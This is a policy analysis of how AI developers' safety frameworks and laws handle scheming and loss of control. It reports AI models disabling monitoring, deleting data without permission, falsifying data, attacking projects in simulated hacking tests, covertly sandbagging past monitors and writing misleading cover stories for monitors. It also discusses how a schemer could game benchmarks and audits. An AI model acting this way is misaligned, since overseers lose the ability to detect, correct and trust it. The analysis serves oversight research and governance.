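OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra is that it behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misalignment, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, and Sol 73 times. It flagged no actions that looked like part of a broader misaligned plan, the category that would include scheming.

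The comparison is probably right about ordinary overreach. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol. But flags still fell by more than half in the tasks where neither model mentioned this.

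Two outside evaluators were also cautious. Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task in which they had a reason to falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But at one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples across Apollo's tests. Apollo had three days in total and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

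The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects in simulations of difficult hacking tests. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so nobody knows whether it would do the same to real projects. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

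This is respectable evidence about how Astra usually behaves, and more than most developers publish. OpenAI later explained in *How we measure alignment* (2026) what its tests, monitoring and audits can each reveal and where they fall short.

### A sandbagging result with no trigger attached

In the same card, OpenAI reports that it instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, and that its monitors often failed to detect this. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably," a finding that a direct trigger would have made decisive.

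OpenAI had listed this ability as a research category 17 months earlier. The card discusses it in the chapter on monitorability (how well monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour) rather than the one on preparedness, which sets out the ratings and required safeguards. The finding therefore did not change Astra's rating. Astra was already Critical in one tracked area, so OpenAI's 2025 sketch would have required the case for its safeguards to hold up against a model that can sandbag. The public card doesn't go through that case step by step, but it says the alignment results make OpenAI confident in deploying Astra.

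A reasonable defence of this is that OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, and being able to do something on instruction is different from being inclined to do it. But that defence rests on the model's propensities, and most of the evidence for it comes from tests of a model that often suspects it is being tested.

OpenAI also argues from inability. Its tests suggest that Astra cannot disguise complicated reasoning as innocent-looking text, so it could probably evade monitors only on tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down. In Balesni and colleagues' terms, the model cannot obfuscate its reasoning but might hide it. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* considers the claim that Astra cannot obfuscate unjustified. Even if the claim is correct, the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is growing quickly. The UK institute's results suggest that,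 without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems about ten times as long as earlier models could. A model that can sandbag covertly might also fail a test of hidden reasoning on purpose.

One sentence in the card is close to a proper if-then commitment. OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This gives a trigger and the evidence that would replace monitoring, both of which concern scheming more directly than anything in the 2025 framework, but it doesn't specify the limit. OpenAI could set a numerical limit using tests it already runs, which measure how often monitors catch its models and how well the models control their written reasoning.

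### What OpenAI monitors, and whether it had promised to

OpenAI now monitors its models extensively. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the probes flag, AI agents that investigate further, and people who respond. According to its August account, OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

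The August account also includes a good rule for uncertain alarms. When the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, so a model might keep working for an hour before anyone stops it. METR's October 2026 review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the monitoring as it stood in July.

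OpenAI had promised some of this in advance. Its framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with Astra's hacking skills, and the August finding about Astra led the company to extend monitoring from training and evaluation to all of the model's work with tools. But the framework hadn't specified the safeguards, and OpenAI chose the coverage, the alerts and the 30-minute rule after the model existed.

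OpenAI introduced the requirement for models at Sol's level only after the Hugging Face breach, and it had not monitored all such runs before then. None of its earlier texts had set a trigger by saying that a model as capable as Sol would need this protection. OpenAI deserves credit for learning from the accident and improving its practice, but an if-then commitment is meant to have the protection ready before an accident.

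A company can also drop a practice more easily if it never promised to keep it. If monitoring became too expensive, OpenAI could reduce it for a model below the cybersecurity thresholds without breaking the 2025 framework. The same is true of its voluntary scheme for disclosing cases of misalignment, which *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced in September along with six reports.

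OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its safety rules that may fix this, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would be stronger than any capability trigger because it would apply to every such run, whatever the model had scored. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework that would codify the practice.

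OpenAI (2026) already covers loss of control in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, took the opposite approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. To address loss of control, it said it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a public benchmark. It planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks.

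Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK to distinguish lying from being wrong. Testers first ask the model neutral questions to learn what it believes, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as speaking for a company that wants to deny an embarrassing fact. The model has lied if its statement contradicts the belief it expressed earlier. Repeating a mistaken belief doesn't count as a lie.

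This is the most checkable commitment of any in this area. Anyone with access to the model can run the public version of the benchmark and compare the result with the limit. The limit is a lenient one, though, and has no margin. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43 percent for Grok 4 and 49 percent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around 49 percent is:

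0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 46 to 52 percent

So a model that passed at 49 percent might really be over the limit.

A stricter threshold would still miss scheming, because MASK measures how readily a model lies when given a reason to, not whether it can deceive people who are trying to catch it. A schemer that recognised the benchmark could answer honestly and score close to zero. It could also give the same false answer to the neutral and pressured questions, which MASK would count as an honest mistake. A harmless model that plays the part of a company spokesman too obediently could fail.

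If Halden adopted xAI's rule, the 25 flaws that its model slipped past Monitor A would be irrelevant. The model could keep its access as long as it told the truth often enough about other things. xAI's threshold usefully rules out deploying a model that lies in most of these situations, but it applies to a propensity that a schemer can control.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model that reached its high-risk threshold, and to stop developing one that reached its critical threshold, until it had reduced the risk. Neither threshold concerned deception or loss of control, so the framework required nothing of Meta if a model became very good at deceiving people or escaping their control.

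Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks the same month, and each included a proxy. Microsoft tracked "advanced autonomy", which it described as the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon's threshold was AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Amazon described the danger mainly as faster progress towards weapons and hacking tools.

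Amazon's threshold is about as high as Anthropic's current one for automated research, and Amazon had no lower threshold for sabotage. Halden's model would probably fall well short of Amazon's threshold. Microsoft's wording might cover the model, since getting planted flaws past a reviewer is arguably expert work, but Microsoft would have to decide that itself.

These are the companies' 2025 texts. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly for California and European Union laws that also apply to other large developers, so some of its rivals have since had the same reason to address loss of control.

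### Chinese developers and the overall count

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with a published policy in 2025. Of the eight Seoul signatories without one, three were Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, had not signed. Both joined a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024 that covers red-teaming and transparency but sets no capability thresholds.

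The best Chinese text on scheming is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. When the laboratory applied the framework to current models, it tested strategic deception and scheming as a separate area. Most models stayed below the yellow line in that area, but some reasoning models crossed it. Commercial developers could adopt the framework, but the laboratory's test results do not oblige them to do anything.

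By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had written a threshold based on a model's ability to get past oversight, though only an illustrative one. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not written any. Anthropic followed in 2026.

### The five questions applied

The table covers whatever part of each text comes closest to a trigger for scheming.

| Developer and text | Could an outsider tell? | Test and score? | Safety margin? | Replacement evidence? | Who decides, and what if it isn't ready? |
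|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research categories (April 2025) | No | None | None | Safeguards should hold up against the ability; no standard of proof | Leadership, advised by a safety group; no delay tied to these categories |
| xAI, dishonesty limit (August 2025) | Yes, by running the benchmark | MASK, below 50 percent | None | None beyond a lower score | xAI; no deployment until the rate falls |
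| Microsoft, advanced autonomy (February 2025) | Hardly | No score | Early tests meant to give warning | None specific to a model's goals | Microsoft's executives; a pause if they cannot reduce the risk |
| Amazon, automated AI research (February 2025) | Only in a clear case | No score | None stated | None specific to a model's goals | Amazon's leadership; no deployment without adequate safeguards |
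| Meta (February 2025) | No trigger | None | None | None | Does not arise |
| Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI (2025) | No published framework | None | None | None | Does not arise |

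## Whether the commitments could bind: incentives, escape clauses, revision and law

Halden's illustrative commitment lets a board committee overrule the company's chief executive. But Halden wrote the commitment, appointed the committee and could publish a new version at any time. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are in much the same position with their real policies. A company in this position may keep its word because its staff believe in the policy, because breaking it would be embarrassing, or because a law requires it. The best evidence of how strongly the first two reasons bind a company is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its best-known promise.

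### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the protections weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped the wording. GovAI points out that Anthropic also used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, but now starts from weaker protections, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place.

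Karnofsky, who made the general case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite after joining Anthropic full-time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends it in a personal capacity. He writes that such policies were meant to make developers work urgently on protections, to test practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He thinks the old policy partly succeeded. He believes its published goal got teams with other priorities to cooperate, and that Anthropic's models would otherwise be easier to trick into helping with weapons.

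### What it costs to declare a trigger met

Suppose Halden grades its own tests. Its model clearly slips 19 flaws past Monitor A, and in three more cases the monitor gives a faint warning that nobody follows up. If Halden counts those three as successes for the model, the score rises to 22 and the model loses its access to the code; otherwise it keeps its access. Either count is defensible, but a company that stands to lose months of work will probably find the lower one more convincing.

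Karnofsky describes feeling this kind of pressure at Anthropic. People generally understood the old policy's higher thresholds, for advanced weapons work and for dramatically faster AI research, to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little public benefit that he could see. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the protections adequate. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

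This damaging criticism of the company's risk assessments is more believable because it comes from an employee. It is also a serious objection to if-then commitments in general, because the more a company would lose by declaring a trigger met, the less outsiders can rely on its statement that the trigger has not been met.

Karnofsky's solution is to separate the finding from the penalty. A Risk Report describes the risk but triggers no automatic consequence, so its writers have less reason to distort their conclusions. Mowshowitz accepts that this should make the reports more honest, but objects in a review of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that nothing in the policy now prevents the release of a finished model. Anthropic promises a strong argument, but also decides what counts as strong. Mowshowitz adds that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that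 would make it pause, its attempt to govern itself has failed, even if it deserves credit for noticing the problem.

The pressure should be weaker for deception than for Karnofsky's examples, which mostly concern security that nobody can yet build. The junior-researcher threshold required an affirmative case about misaligned goals, plus a level of security that Anthropic already had. Anthropic wrote a report to that standard for Opus 4.6 while saying that the model had not crossed the threshold, so admitting a crossing would probably have added little burden.

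A company can also choose a smaller penalty. Halden's commitment starts by taking the model off the training code, which is much less disruptive than stopping all development. Its last step is to stop training more capable models after 90 days without an adequate safety case, and that would bring back much of the pressure Karnofsky describes. Halden would then depend heavily on its outside evaluator to count the flaws honestly.

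### The grey zone

Karnofsky's other main argument is about what he calls the grey zone, where a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but cannot convince most people that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which guard against the model being stolen or helping with weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

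Early plans for these policies assumed that a company would reach a clear line, announce that AI had become dangerous, and have a realistic chance of getting governments to act. Karnofsky now expects companies to spend a long time in the grey zone before reaching such a line. He thinks a company that paused there would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its rivals, who might find it easier to raise money and hire people. It might also lose influence, because the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose ending it.

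The grey zone is probably wider for deception than for weapons, because a model being audited for scheming may be working against the audit. For weapons, researchers can at least measure how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is scheming. An audit finds nothing suspicious in 95 percent of honest models, but also in 60 percent of schemers, because many of them recognise the tests. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is scheming is:

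(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7 percent

If the audit does find something suspicious, the chance is:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 47 percent

A 7 percent chance of scheming is far too high to reassure anyone, and at 47 percent a government or a competitor could still easily say that the model is probably fine. The developer would be in the grey zone whatever the audit found. Karnofsky is similarly pessimistic about misalignment, writing that the size of the risk is very uncertain, that key dangers may not appear until systems are highly advanced, and that developers may end up with only an educated guess.

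This is a good argument against promising to pause as a way of warning the world, but a much weaker one against having a trigger. An inability argument expires when the developer enters the grey zone, because the developer can no longer show that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer can then demand better evidence before giving the model sensitive access, without having to convince anyone else that the danger is real. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it adopted stronger protections under its policy while the evidence was still unclear.

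A trigger also helps in the grey zone because it gives people a definite moment to react to. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in an earlier post by Mowshowitz (2026) on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worried that without such thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

### Promises that may turn out wrong

Karnofsky also thinks good binding promises are harder to write than he used to believe. A promise meant to make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later will make it harder to do the right thing if the company has predicted the future badly. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general.

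Karnofsky's main example is security. The old policy led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He considers this a pretty good bet, but worries that the effort took attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky now prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic publishes such targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but says they are not hard commitments. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards them. By 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the targets by launching a set of ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. This suggests that the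 roadmap can lead to action, though targets met so quickly may not have been very ambitious.

Achievability is an awkward standard for commitments about deception because nobody knows whether good evidence about a model's goals can be obtained. A company that promises only what it is confident it can deliver will make its weakest promises about the dangers it understands least. It can avoid much of this problem by promising to limit the model's access. Halden may never find a way to show that its model is trustworthy, but it can always keep the model out of its training code. This would slow Halden's research if the model does much of it, but it wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough.

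### Escape clauses

METR's original 2023 proposal included an exception for competition. A developer could continue scaling if it thought other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too dire, partly because a company in a less clear-cut situation could not honestly say the danger was immediate.

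According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's.

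In the current policy Anthropic needs no such exception in most situations, because it promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors have strong protections. Mowshowitz points out that these conditions leave out the most likely case, a strong competitor with worse protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does set some procedure for that case. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If the company also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

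That argument can be reasonable for weapons advice. If a terrorist can already get the advice from one company's model, a second model that gives the same advice may add very little danger. Scheming is different because each company's model can sabotage that company. Suppose each developer's model has an independent 2 percent chance of carrying out a catastrophic sabotage. With four developers, the chance that at least one model succeeds is:

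1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8 percent

With a fifth developer it becomes:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 percent

The fifth developer adds 1.8 percentage points, nearly as much as it would if it were the only developer. The increase would be smaller if the models were likely to scheme in the same circumstances, for example because the companies train them in similar ways. Even so, a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason for a developer to relax protections against its own model.

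Anthropic's better argument for flexibility is that a cautious company that falls behind can no longer study the most advanced models or influence the industry. This may justify building a model that a strict policy would forbid. It is a much weaker reason to let that model edit training code without good evidence about the model, although restricting the model's work would also slow the company down.

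### Changing the text before it applies

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. It issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026, although it describes several of the recent changes as minor. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year.

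That history makes it unlikely that Anthropic rewrote the policy in response to Opus 4.6. But the rewrite removed the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after the company had said that the model's distance from it was unclear. The duty to produce an affirmative case therefore ended before Anthropic had declared that any model had triggered it.

Many people had believed that Anthropic would not rewrite its policy this way. Mowshowitz quotes a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolded a critic for saying the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and called the conditions "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After the rewrite, Hubinger explained that the 2023 comment was about what the text said, not whether it might change.

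That distinction is accurate but would not have helped many readers in 2023, because people who ask when a company will pause usually want to know what it will do. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that the company and many of its staff made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and calls this "pretty poor judgement".

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to follow the old text whatever the consequences. Habryka considers that text unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but that announcing this in advance was more honest than breaking them quietly later. Mowshowitz now treats the policy as a statement of intent and has promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic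 ever accepts a long and costly pause.

Karnofsky complains that people treated the old policy as a "sacred cow", which made it hard to correct. Mowshowitz replies that their anger was the enforcement mechanism. Both seem right, because a voluntary promise binds a company only if breaking it harms the company, and the threat of that harm also discourages the company from fixing a bad promise.

GovAI's reviewers began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its pledge to pause and follow it, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the pledge but use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its risks. The reviewers prefer the third option, and value the Risk Reports especially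 because they also cover models Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports, and they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They also think it could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

GovAI's reasoning about the broad pledge to pause is persuasive, but Anthropic could have dropped that pledge and still required itself to write an affirmative case before giving a model sensitive access. It had just shown with Opus 4.6 that it could write something close to one. For deception, losing this smaller requirement probably matters more than losing the pledge.

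A company could also protect its commitments from last-minute changes and still be able to revise them. Halden could promise 90 days' notice before loosening its trigger, and apply the looser version only to models whose training begins after the notice period ends. Halden could break this promise too, but it could no longer raise the trigger from 20 to 30 on the day a model scored 25 and claim to have followed its policy.

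### Commitments a company would have made earlier

Under another proposal, meant to avoid revision altogether, companies would act as if they had written if-then commitments several years ago and adopt the protections they would have promised then. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that developers should pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done something like this in experiments. Under the proposal, companies should therefore pause at least until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place.

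People in 2020 had no finished model to sell, so they might have set a stricter standard than a company that has grown used to each small increase in risk. But nobody made this promise, and anyone reconstructing it today can choose wording that gives the answer they want. "Appears to deceive people" is also a very low bar, which a weak model could meet in a contrived test. And safety researchers may never agree on the protections, so the pause might never end.

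Anthropic's 2023 policy is a better guide because it is a written commitment. Opus 4.6 would very likely have passed the policy's self-replication test. The policy would then have required protection against theft and misuse, but no evidence about the model's goals, so a company could keep such a commitment and still have no way to address scheming.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets the developer set the framework's thresholds.

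SB 53, as signed, addresses loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes severe harm from a model that evades its developer's control, and a developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. If a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the developer must also tell the state within 15 days, provided that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. This is an if-then rule about scheming, but it applies only after the developer has detected the deception, and it requires only a report, not new protections.

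GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The law is largely meant to produce evidence for later policy. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

The law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is small for a large developer. A company that earned $10 million a day from a new model would make back a $1 million fine in less than two and a half hours.

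Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers legal requirements in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce the policy's threshold for misaligned AI. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic avoids the word "commitments" for its roadmap goals so that missing one cannot violate California's SB 53 or New York's law.

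New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, went further and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but only from January 2027, so New York could not have enforced the act in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third from Illinois and finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

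The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a trigger. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and lists deception among the possible causes. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable levels based on what models can do, including at least one that its own model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, try to prevent sandbagging in its tests, and not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable.

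If Halden signed the Code, its framework would have to cover loss of control, which Meta's 2025 framework left out. But Halden would still choose the capability, the score and its own definition of acceptable risk. A regulator could challenge a very lenient choice, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying law. This is a stronger check than any in the American laws, though regulators would have to judge the same uncertain evidence as the company.

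The most obvious test of SB 53 in its first year was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply, and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. The law probably did not apply because most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the breach, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. By then OpenAI had greatly expanded its own monitoring, so its request fits Karnofsky's observation that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do.

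### Release decisions in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

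If that is right, it would be hard to argue that these models are too weak to scheme. But the sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no figures for how often the models behaved this way or how often monitors caught them. Outsiders would have learned much more from a published test and score.

Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. Both companies therefore show some caution beyond what their published triggers require. But employees who want more caution must persuade colleagues who already have a powerful model and good commercial reasons to use it. An if-then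 commitment is supposed to settle that disagreement before the model exists.

Keeping a model inside the company also does little to protect against scheming. Halden's model could sabotage the training code it edits without ever being released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Yet under Anthropic's policy, an internal model that crosses the sabotage threshold does not automatically lose sensitive access.
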